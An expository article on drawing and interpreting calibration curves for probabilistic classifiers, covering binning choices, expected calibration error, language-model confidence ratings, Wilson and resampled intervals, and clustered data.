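# Calibration Curves for Probabilistic Classifiers: Binning, Kernel Smoothing, Minimum Bin Counts and Rare Events

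## What it means for predicted probabilities to be calibrated

A probabilistic classifier assigns each case a predicted probability that some event occurs. It may be a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30%, a medical model that puts a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease at 12%, or a neural network that attaches a confidence to each label it gives an image. The predictions are calibrated if they match how often the event happens. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A calibration curve, the usual way to show this agreement, plots the observed frequency of the event against the predicted probability. For a well-calibrated classifier, the curve runs close to the diagonal, where the two are equal.

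Write f for the prediction and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event occurs and y = 0 if it does not. Each case then supplies a pair (f, y). Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, define the calibration function as

μ(f) = E[y | f],

the average outcome among all cases with the prediction f. Since y is always 0 or 1, that average is simply the share of those cases in which the event occurs. Perfect calibration means μ(f) = f. The condition applies only to probabilities the classifier actually uses, as DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *Comparing Probability Forecasters*, make explicit: someone who never forecasts 95% cannot be miscalibrated there.

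Suppose μ(0.3) = 0.2, so that rain follows only one in five of the 30% forecasts. The forecaster then overestimates the chance of rain at that level. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) reports a common suggestion for such cases, which is to read the forecaster's 30% as 20%. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so, as Dawid pointed out, it doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a particular day, a notion he doubted had much practical meaning.

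### Why every calibration curve is an average

We cannot observe μ directly. Each case's outcome is either 0 or 1, so a prediction of 0.7 will be off by 0.7 or 0.3, however good the classifier is. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, uses this example to explain why a single case can match its prediction exactly only when that prediction is 0 or 1. But if ten cases each have a prediction of 0.7 and the event occurs in seven of them, the observed rate equals the prediction.

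Real classifiers seldom give ten cases the same prediction. A model that outputs 0.6983 for one patient may never output 0.6983 again. The analyst therefore has to pool cases with similar predictions, assuming that μ does not change much between them, and methods for drawing a calibration curve differ in how they do this. One can divide the range of probabilities into bins and average the outcomes within each, take a weighted average in which cases with nearby predictions count more, or fit the best curve that never decreases. These are all forms of regression, the estimation of an average outcome from another variable, and Błasiok and Nakkiran treat calibration curves in those terms. The curve, also called a reliability diagram, estimates the population function μ from a finite sample.

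How far off can such an average be? An outcome that occurs with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent outcomes of this kind has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root,

√(p(1 − p)/n),

is the standard error of a proportion, the typical distance between an observed rate and the probability behind it. For ten cases at 0.7 it is √(0.21/10), or about 0.14. Six, seven and eight events therefore all lie within one standard error of the forecast, and a perfectly calibrated model will produce exactly seven only about 27% of the time. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks slowly as cases accumulate: halving it takes four times as many.

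### Calibration and discrimination

A classifier discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the cases in which the event occurs than to the others. Good discrimination and calibration can each occur without the other.

A forecaster who always announces the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is perfectly calibrated. Where it rains on three days in ten, this means announcing a 30% chance of rain every day. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "clearly useless", since anyone who knows the climate already knows the forecast. Stallard had earlier made the same point in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a report on a trial at the Philadelphia office of the US Weather Bureau. He remarked that forecasters could match the observed frequency of rain very well by always stating a value near the climatological average, but that there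 would be very little point in doing so.

A model that predicts a 0.6 chance of rain for every day on which rain falls and 0.4 for every dry day ranks the days perfectly. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it. This model's AUC is 1, the maximum, but its probabilities are badly wrong because rain always follows a prediction of 0.6 and never follows one of 0.4. More generally, halving all of a model's predictions halves the event rates they imply but doesn't change their order or the AUC.

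Calibration matters when people act on predicted probabilities. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on data from two million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, a doctor who chose the model with the higher AUC would select nearly twice as many men for treatment, many of them with an actual risk below the threshold.

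A common single-number summary, the Brier score, mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome,

(1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and lower is better. (When Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced it, he summed over both classes, rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one.) Foster and Hart (2022) describe the score as a sum of two parts, a calibration score and a refinement score, the latter a measure of how well the forecasts sort the cases. With three rainy days in ten, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, all of it from refinement. The model that says 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.16, all of it from miscalibration. So the miscalibrated model wins, and reasonably enough, since its forecasts carry far more information and an analyst who noticed the pattern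 could repair them at once. But a good Brier score is clearly no evidence that the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Foster and Hart have a complaint about the opposite mistake: a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, so that calibration by itself does not identify an expert.

### Four levels of calibration

"Calibrated" can mean several things. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) ranks them, from least to most strict, as mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration.

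Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the base rate, which even a poor model can achieve. For example, a model might predict 0.9 for a hundred patients who all stay healthy and 0.1 for a hundred who all fall ill. Its average prediction is 0.5 and half the patients fall ill, so it meets the requirement.

Weak calibration asks in addition that the predictions be neither too extreme nor too timid overall. To check it, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the prediction:

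log-odds of the event = a + b × log(f/(1 − f)).

The slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The intercept a, estimated with the slope held at 1, should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk overall. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for coronary artery disease, built on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope there was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the predictions were too extreme and, overall, too high. Ignoring the intercept, a slope of 0.63 means that a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 80%, and a predicted 10% to about 20%.

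Calibration usually means moderate calibration, where the event rate among patients with the same predicted risk equals that risk, or μ(f) = f. A calibration curve tests this level of calibration. A slope and an intercept are not enough to test it because they cannot capture a bend in the curve. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a model that used the raw biomarker instead. On those same patients, the slope and intercept were perfect, but a flexible calibration curve departed from the diagonal.

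Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of predictor values. A moderately calibrated model can be far from strongly calibrated, since a prediction of 25% may pool one group of patients whose risk is 15% with another whose risk is 35%. The same paper gives an example in which two of the model's four effects are too large and two are too small. The curve lies on the diagonal, but the separate groups scatter around it. Strong calibration is nearly impossible to check. Four predictors with three values each already make 81 combinations, and in a sample of 100 patients many combinations contained a single person, so their observed rate was 0 or 1. The groups did not settle on the diagonal even with 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 more to test it, and did so only with ten million of each.

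Van Calster and colleagues conclude that strong calibration is a utopian goal and that moderate calibration is the right one to pursue, mainly because of what moderate calibration guarantees about decisions. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold. The policy is judged by the benefit of treating people who have the event against the harm of treating people who do not, weighted to suit that threshold. Van Calster and colleagues prove that with a moderately calibrated model, this policy never does worse than treating everybody or treating nobody, though a strongly calibrated model may do better. The guarantee depends on the true calibration function, which has to be estimated from data, and they suggest using at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without to establish moderate calibration.

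At every level of calibration, a model must be tested on cases that were not used to fit it. Logistic regression, fitted in the standard way, is weakly calibrated on its own fitting data by construction, so a perfect slope there is not evidence of calibration on new cases. The problem is worse for flexible models, which fit some of the random noise in the data and then make predictions that are too extreme on new cases. Van Calster and colleagues found this overfitting when they fitted a model of the correct form to only 100 simulated patients and tested it on 10,000 new ones. Cases used to adjust the probabilities afterwards must also be kept out of the test, because the adjustment is a form of fitting too.

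### From rain tables to machine learning

Most of these ideas come from weather forecasting, where the forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and learns the answer a day later. Historians long credited W. E. Cooke's 1906 work with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, but Murphy (1998) reports in *The early history of probability forecasts* that parts of the reasoning are older. Wilks judges in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that the first recognisably modern forecasts, which gave a numerical probability for a clearly defined event, may be those that Cleve Hallenbeck described in 1920. The Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, issued them for the Pecos Valley. Błasiok and Nakkiran trace the reliability diagram to Hallenbeck's tables, which grouped the forecasts into probability ranges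 and counted how often rain followed.

In 1950 Brier printed a similar table for 85 forecasts and concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust his scale. The Philadelphia trial, which ran from February 1963 to January 1965, produced much fuller tables. For the period 12 to 24 hours ahead, Stallard reports 61 forecasts of 60%, and rain followed 37 of them, or 61%. For 36 to 48 hours ahead the agreement looks poorer, since rain followed only 5 of the 16 forecasts of 50%. But the standard error for 16 cases at 0.5 is 0.125, so the shortfall of 0.19 is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence of poor calibration.

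The Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and the records grew quickly. Wilks mentions about 12,000 forecasts from a single half-year in 1980. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed the American programmes in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* and found that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. A few years later, DeGroot and Fienberg formally described a forecaster by two functions, one for how often the forecaster gives each probability and one for how often rain follows it. They called the quality that separates an informative forecaster from one who always gives the base rate "refinement".

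Machine learning researchers began studying calibration around 2001, and interest rose sharply after 2017, when Guo and colleagues published examples of miscalibration in deep neural networks. Lane estimates that researchers have proposed about ten new measures of calibration every year since, and counts 82 major ones. The diagrams used to show calibration have changed much less. Błasiok and Nakkiran find that deep learning studies still regularly use the binned diagram, and that it appears in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on the language model GPT-4.

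## Building a calibration curve from bins

A binned calibration curve takes only sorting, counting and averaging. The analyst collects cases with known outcomes, none of which went into fitting the model, and then:

1. sorts them by predicted probability;
2. chooses edges that divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins;
3. computes for each bin the number of cases, their mean prediction and the observed rate, which is the share of them in which the event occurred;
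4. plots one point per bin, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis;
5. adds the diagonal and a histogram of the predictions.

A point above the diagonal means that the event happened more often than the model predicted for that bin, and a point below it means less often. A point looks the same whether it is based on five cases or five thousand, so the histogram shows how many cases each bin contains. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, explain that the histogram's bars usually cover the same bins as the curve. Some researchers draw the bars on a logarithmic scale so that a nearly empty bin stays visible next to a full one.

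When a classifier chooses among more than two labels, machine learning researchers usually take "the top label is correct" as the event and the model's confidence in that label as the prediction. Guo and colleagues drew their calibration diagrams for neural networks this way in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), using bins of equal width.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has made 200 predictions, and the analyst sorts them into five bins of width 0.2. The gap in each bin is the observed rate minus the mean prediction.

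| Bin | Cases | Mean prediction | Events | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.08 | 6 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 50 | 0.27 | 16 | 0.32 | +0.05 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 30 | 0.48 | 13 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 15 | 0.71 | 12 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| 0.8–1 | 5 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

In the second bin, for example, the event occurred in 16 of 50 cases, a rate of 0.32, which is 0.05 above the mean prediction of 0.27. The curve stays near the diagonal for the first four points and then drops sharply at the last. Overall, the model's predictions sum to about 51 events and 50 occurred, so its mean calibration is almost perfect.

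Two numbers commonly summarise the gaps. Write n for the total number of cases, and nₖ, f̄ₖ and ȳₖ for the number of cases, the mean prediction and the observed rate in bin k. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

binned ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |ȳₖ − f̄ₖ|.

The maximum calibration error is simply the largest absolute gap:

maxₖ |ȳₖ − f̄ₖ|.

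Both formulas appear, for ten bins, in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). For the five bins above, the binned ECE is

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.047 + 0.075 × 0.09 + 0.025 × 0.30 ≈ 0.044.

Counting events gives the same answer. The predictions in the first bin add up to 8 events, 2 more than occurred, and the differences in the other bins are 2.5, 1.4, 1.35 and 1.5. The five differences total 8.75 events, and 8.75/200 is 0.044.

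The word "expected" suits the true ECE, the average of |μ(f) − f| over the whole population, better than it suits the binned number. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, prefers "estimated calibration error" for the binned number because it comes from a sample. The binned number is also a biased estimate of the true ECE.

The maximum calibration error here is 0.30, and it comes from a bin of five cases. One more event among those five would have raised the observed rate to 0.80, changed the gap to −0.10 and reduced the maximum to 0.10, while the ECE would only have fallen from 0.044 to 0.039. Guo and colleagues recommend the maximum for high-risk applications, where the worst error matters more than the average. That aim is sensible, but the largest gap is often in the bin with the fewest cases, where it may well be noise, so a maximum calibration error means little without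 the size of that bin.

### Why the point belongs at the mean prediction

Some diagrams plot each point at the midpoint of its bin. *Probability Verification*, a web page from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, groups forecasts into 10% intervals with midpoints of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The midpoint approximates the mean prediction well only if the predictions are spread evenly across the bin, and they often aren't.

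Suppose a bin from 0 to 0.1 holds 100 cases, 90 with a prediction of 0.01 and 10 with a prediction of 0.06, so the mean prediction is 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the event rate will also be 0.015 on average, and a point plotted at the mean prediction will on average fall on the diagonal. If the point is plotted at the bin's midpoint, 0.05, the model will appear to overestimate the risk more than threefold.

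If μ(f) = f for every prediction in a bin, then the average of μ(f) over the bin equals the average of f, however the predictions are spread. It need not equal the bin's midpoint. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) plot the mean prediction for this reason in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, and Lane also recommends it. In the five-bin example, using midpoints would change the first gap from 0.02 to 0.04 and the second from 0.05 to 0.02.

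### Empty bins and tied predictions

A bin without cases has no observed rate, because calculating one would mean dividing zero by zero. The *calibration_curve* function in the Python library scikit-learn leaves out empty bins, so an analyst who asks for ten bins may get seven points. Empty bins also add nothing to the ECE. A line joining the points on either side of an empty bin can mislead readers, because it looks like evidence about a range in which the model made no predictions.

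Empty bins are common. Lane mentions a histogram from Guo and colleagues in which an image classifier put no cases in the two lowest confidence bins. Pathak and colleagues forecast storms with ensembles of 16 simulations and base the probability on how far the simulations agree. Their curves for the most intense storms rightly stop below a probability of 0.4, because it was rare for most of the simulations to produce such a storm.

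When tied predictions fall exactly on a bin edge, analysts need a rule for which bin to put them in. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) uses a typical rule, in which each bin includes its lower edge and excludes its upper one, except that the last bin also includes 1. Other analysts include the upper edge instead. The choice hardly matters for continuous predictions because very few of them fall on an edge.

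The choice of which bin includes an edge value can matter when people issue the forecasts, because many may fall exactly on an edge. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes meteorologists who, under certain conditions, raised the chance of a thunderstorm to exactly 30% over most of a tropical region. As a result, the 30–40% bin held many more official forecasts than automated ones. If each bin included its upper edge instead of its lower one, all the 30% forecasts would move to the 20–30% bin, changing two points on the curve even though the forecasts were the same. A rounding error in the last stored digit of a probability can also move forecasts across an edge.

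### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of probability, as in the example. Their edges are easy to read and stay the same from one model to the next, but the number of cases per bin can vary greatly. To make equal-mass bins, the analyst sorts the predictions and cuts the list into parts with equal numbers of cases, so the edges depend on the predictions.

The usual argument for equal-mass bins is that they give every point a reasonable amount of data. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models, uses them because a good model answering four-option questions seldom has a confidence below 0.25, which leaves the lowest equal-width bins empty or unreliable. *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) finds that most of the literature favours bins with roughly equal error bars. For data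 with unequal weights, it chooses bins so that the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of their sum is similar in every bin. When all weights are equal, this ratio is 1/nₖ, where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, so the rule produces equal-mass bins.

Equal-mass bins lose detail where predictions are sparse. In the example, five equal-mass bins would hold 40 cases each. The top bin would contain the five cases above 0.8, the fifteen between 0.6 and 0.8, and the upper twenty of the thirty between 0.4 and 0.6. A single point, with a mean prediction somewhere between 0.62 and 0.68, would cover half the probability scale, and the drop at the top of the curve would vanish. That may matter little when the drop comes from five cases. But if doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 0.8, they need to know about those patients in particular, and the curve would no longer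 show them separately.

Pathak and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first count forecasts in 101 narrow bins centred at intervals of 0.01 from 0 to 1, then merge neighbouring bins until each holds roughly the same number of forecasts, subject to a minimum count. They also cap the width of each merged bin at 0.1. Storm probabilities cluster near zero, so without that cap the equal-mass rule would merge the sparse upper range into one misleadingly broad bin.

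The number of bins is a separate choice, and conventions differ. scikit-learn uses five by default and offers a rule that takes the cube root of the number of cases and rounds up. The language-model study uses Sturges' rule, log₂ n + 1, also rounded up and with a minimum of five, which gives 11 bins for its 1,000 questions. For 200 cases, the cube root gives 6 bins and Sturges' rule gives 9. For a million cases, they give 100 and 21, so the choice still requires judgement. Lane notes that analysts usually pick 10, 15 or 20 bins without much justification. Lane also notes that Kängsepp and colleagues chose the number by cross-validation (testing each candidate on cases held back from the fit) and arrived at 14 for 5,000 cases, well within the usual range.

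### How the edges change the picture

Suppose the analyst in the example decides that five cases are too few and merges the top two bins. The merged bin has 20 cases, a mean prediction of 0.76 and an observed rate of 0.75, so its point lies almost exactly on the diagonal. The binned ECE falls from 0.044 to 0.030 and the maximum calibration error from 0.30 to 0.05, although the model hasn't changed. The fourth bin had more events than predicted and the fifth had fewer, and these errors nearly cancel in the merged bin.

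Splitting a bin has the opposite effect. Suppose the thirty cases in the middle bin consist of fifteen with a prediction of 0.42, of which 3 had the event, and fifteen with a prediction of 0.54, of which 10 did. Their separate gaps are −0.22 and +0.13, but their combined gap is only −0.05. Giving each group its own bin would raise the ECE from 0.044 to 0.063. Splitting a bin can never lower the binned ECE or the maximum calibration error, because errors in opposite directions can cancel only within a bin. If every prediction in the bin errs in the same direction, the ECE stays the same.

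Moving a bin edge, or moving a case across one, can raise or lower binned measures of calibration. Lane lists this as a basic weakness of these measures. If one prediction in the example rose from 0.799 to 0.801, and the event occurred in that case, the top bin would have four events in six cases, and the maximum calibration error would fall from 0.30 to 0.22.

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, describe the ambiguity that comes from different binning procedures as a long-noted shortcoming. Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate this with 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016, produced by statistically correcting the European weather centre's ensemble. They drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different curves. The 10-bin curve has a sharp upward spike, which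 the preprint of the same work, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), places at a forecast of about 0.25.

The three sets of bins share no edges except 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.25 shares a bin with forecasts from 0.22 to 0.33 in the first version, from 0.20 to 0.30 in the second and from 0.18 to 0.27 in the third. With 92 forecasts in ten bins, there are about nine per bin on average and fewer in the sparse ones, so two or three rainy days that change bins can move a point a long way. Dimitriadis and colleagues find that equal-mass bins can also be unstable, even in large datasets, typically because the same forecast value occurs several times at the boundary between two bins. Their remedy is isotonic regression, which determines the bins from the data.

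### Language models that favour a few numbers

Ties are an extreme problem when language models write out their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 more often than any other number, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases.

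With ten equal-width bins, answers of 90, 95 and 100 all fall in the top bin, but with twenty, those at 90 fall in the bin below. Dai and Wang write that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, differs by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. In their table, however, it rises by 24%, from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20.

The type of bin mattered still more. Here are the ECE values on MMLU that Dai and Wang obtained with ten bins of each type, for the usual scale and for one that runs only from 0 to 20:

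| Model | Confidence scale | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

Judged by equal-width bins, the shorter scale improves calibration considerably. Judged by equal-mass bins, it improves each model's ECE by just 0.003. Dai and Wang found that the shorter scale had the lowest ECE whether they used 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins, but that check could not reveal how much of the improvement depends on the type of bin. (Their main case for the shorter scale rests on another measure, of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and this objection does not affect it.)

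Sometimes the number of bins makes little difference. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares ways to recalibrate models that label every pixel of an image. Recomputing the ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins changed it only slightly for most methods and did not change their ranking. Such data contain many predictions, so even narrow bins can be well filled. A related measure was more sensitive to the number of bins because it weights every non-empty bin equally, so extra bins in sparse regions count as much as full ones.

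An analyst can do the same check in minutes by fixing the bin edges before looking at the outcomes, then redrawing the curve with a few other numbers of bins and with both types of bin. The analyst should put little trust in a bend that appears in only one version.

### When bins are the right choice

These difficulties don't arise if a forecaster uses only a few distinct values. The 60% forecasts from the Philadelphia trial, for example, can all go in one bin. Its mean prediction is exactly 0.6, there are no bin edges to choose, and the observed rate estimates μ(0.6) directly. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) distinguishes such "buckets" from "quasi-buckets", which mix different probabilities. Errors at different predictions can cancel only in a quasi-bucket.

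The original method was to group by the exact value. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe point out in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that early studies of weather forecasts computed a separate rate for each issued probability, from 0.1 to 0.9. Grouping by ranges later became so common that one researcher wrote that measuring reliability required it.

Bins also make sense when users receive only a category. Around 2007 the European weather centre issued its seasonal temperature forecasts in seven unequal probability ranges, among them 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.7 to 1. Someone who learns only that the probability lies between 0.7 and 1 needs to know how often the event occurs after such a forecast, and a curve with the same seven bins shows this. However, grouping forecasts into categories discards information. Stephenson and colleagues examined this loss with 4,928 forecasts of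 whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, which had a Brier score of 0.19. With a single category, every forecast becomes the base rate of about one half and the score rises to 0.25. The differences within bins still mattered with five bins or fewer, and mattered less as the number of bins grew.

For continuous predictions, Stephenson and colleagues regard binning as a crude form of smoothing, which makes the curve less noisy but adds some bias. Binning is a reasonable first step when there are many cases, and the arithmetic is easy to check.

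The language models fall in between, since their stated confidences are on a nominally fine scale but take few values. It is sensible to give each common value its own bin, which also avoids having to choose bin edges for those values. Averaged over Dai and Wang's three question sets, GPT-5.2 was right in 85% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79% of those it gave with a confidence of 100. Both models are clearly overconfident at their most common value. Values that a model uses only a few times still have to be pooled or left off the curve.

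## Telling miscalibration from sampling noise

In the running example, the last point lies 0.30 below the diagonal, but its bin holds only five cases, so a perfectly calibrated model could have produced it by chance. Suppose all five predictions were exactly 0.9. With a calibrated model, all five cases would have the event 59% of the time, four would have it 33% of the time, and three or fewer about 8% of the time. A result this low is therefore somewhat unusual, but an analyst who checked a dozen such bins would expect to see about one.

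### Confidence intervals and consistency bars

For each point on the curve, an analyst can check whether sampling noise could explain the distance from the diagonal by drawing one of two kinds of interval. A confidence interval surrounds the observed rate and covers the event probabilities that fit the data reasonably well, so the analyst checks whether it reaches the diagonal. A consistency bar surrounds the diagonal at the bin's mean prediction and covers the observed rates that a calibrated model would usually produce, so the analyst checks whether the point lies inside it.

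Consistency bands and confidence bands look alike on a plot, so the caption should say which one is shown. The R software described in CRAN's *Package {reliabilitydiag}* can draw either, with one setting to choose between them. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew both for two forecasting systems and reached the same conclusion with each. The curves stayed mostly within the consistency bands, and the diagonal lay well within the confidence bands.

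The simplest 95% confidence interval for an observed rate ȳ from n cases is

ȳ ± 1.96 √(ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n).

The Wald interval fails near 0 and 1 because it estimates the noise from the observed rate. If all five cases in a bin have the event, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1, even though five cases can't establish that the true rate is 1. The same happens at 0 in a bin with no events. For three events in five cases, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 1.03, and a probability can't exceed 1.

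Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both faults. It keeps every probability p for which the observed rate lies within z = 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at p instead of at ȳ:

|ȳ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[ȳ + z²/2n ± z √(ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

This interval never leaves the range from 0 to 1, and for five events in five it runs from 0.57 to 1. Here are the Wilson intervals for the running example, next to 95% consistency bars calculated from the binomial distribution, on the assumption that every prediction in a bin equals the bin's mean:

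| Bin | Cases | Mean prediction | Observed rate | Wilson interval | Consistency bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.03–0.14 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 50 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.21–0.46 | 0.16–0.40 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.27–0.61 | 0.30–0.67 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 15 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.55–0.93 | 0.47–0.93 |
| 0.8–1 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.23–0.88 | 0.60–1 |

The first four bins give no reason to doubt the model. In the last bin, the consistency bar includes the point, which lies exactly on its end, but the Wilson interval stops at 0.88 and excludes the prediction of 0.90. The Wilson interval relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for five cases at 0.9. The observed rate of 0.60 is 2.24 standard errors from 0.90. Under the normal approximation, a gap at least this large has a probability of 2.5%, but the exact binomial probability is 8%. The Clopper–Pearson interval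 is safer for a bin this small because it uses the binomial distribution directly. It runs from 0.15 to 0.95 and includes 0.90.

A point inside its bar is weak evidence of calibration if the bar is long. If the true event rate in the last bin were 0.7, the model would be badly overconfident there, but with five cases the point would fall below the bar only 16% of the time.

### Bröcker and Smith's resampling method

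The bars in the table also take the number of cases in each bin as fixed. Bröcker and Smith proposed a resampling method that needs neither this assumption nor equal predictions within a bin, and that works with any way of choosing the bins. The R code in *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts* carries it out as follows:

1. draw n predictions at random, with replacement, from the n predictions the model made;
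2. give each drawn prediction p an artificial outcome, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise;
3. sort the drawn predictions into the original bins and compute the observed rate in each;
4. repeat these steps many times, 500 by default;
5. in each bin, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated rates as the ends of the bar.

Step 2 makes the predictions calibrated by construction, so any distance between the simulated points and the diagonal is sampling noise. The bars don't depend on the real outcomes.

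Drawing new predictions as well as simulating outcomes accounts for both sources of variation in the estimate. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* that a new sample would contain different cases, with different predictions, and that the outcomes of those cases would be random. In the running example, the top bin received 5 of the 200 cases, but another sample of 200 from the same population could easily have put 2 or 8 there. If every prediction in that bin is 0.90, resampling the predictions lowers the bottom of its bar from 0.60 to 0.50. The difference is negligible in bins with hundreds of cases.

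The method also shows when a dataset is too small for its bins. The help page for *ReliabilityDiagram*, the same R function, includes an example with 27 forecasts in ten bins. Six of the ten bars run from 0 to 1, so those points would fall within their bars whatever the outcomes were.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the same simulated datasets to test the curve as a whole. They compute a summary, such as the binned ECE, for the real data and for each simulated dataset. The share of simulated values at least as large as the real one is the p-value for the hypothesis that the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

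### Several bins at once

About one calibrated point in twenty should fall outside its 95% bar. If a diagram has ten bins and their points vary independently, a perfectly calibrated model will have at least one point outside its bar about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Points from very small bins fall outside their bars less often, because only a few rates are possible in each bin. For the five-case bar above, this happens under 1% of the time. One stray point among ten is therefore poor evidence of miscalibration, particularly if the analyst came up with a reason for it only after seeing it.

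A simple correction divides the permitted 5% equally among the bins. With ten bins, each point gets a 99.5% bar, and the chance that a calibrated model has any point outside its bar is at most 5%. With the five bins of the running example, the analyst would use 99% bars, and the last one would reach down to 0.40.

A pointwise 95% confidence band gives a guarantee at one probability chosen in advance, and the true calibration function may well fall outside the band elsewhere. A simultaneous 95% band is wider, but it contains the entire function in at least 95% of samples, so an analyst can check the whole diagonal and reject calibration wherever the diagonal leaves the band. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, constructed such a band by assuming that the event rate never falls as the prediction rises. They put the sample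 size needed for a usefully narrow band at 5,000 or more.

Checking each bar separately can also miss a pattern across bins. If the top four points of a diagram all lie below the diagonal, each just inside its bar, together they are stronger evidence of overconfidence than any one of them alone. In the running example, the gaps alternate in sign, as noise would tend to make them.

### Clustered and repeated cases

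All the intervals so far assume that outcomes are independent given the predictions, which is often false. Patients in one hospital share staff and referral patterns, one storm brings rain to several weather stations, and an evaluator may ask a language model the same question five times.

Such cases carry less information than their number suggests. If each cluster contributes m cases to a bin, and the errors of any two cases in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the observed rate grows by a factor of

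1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose a bin has 100 cases, 20 from each of five hospitals, and the correlation between outcomes within a hospital is ρ = 0.15. The variance of the bin's observed event rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.15 = 3.85 times what it would be if the cases were independent. The bin holds about as much information as 26 independent cases, so its error bar should be almost twice as long as the usual calculation makes it. An analyst who ignores the clustering will find miscalibration too often.

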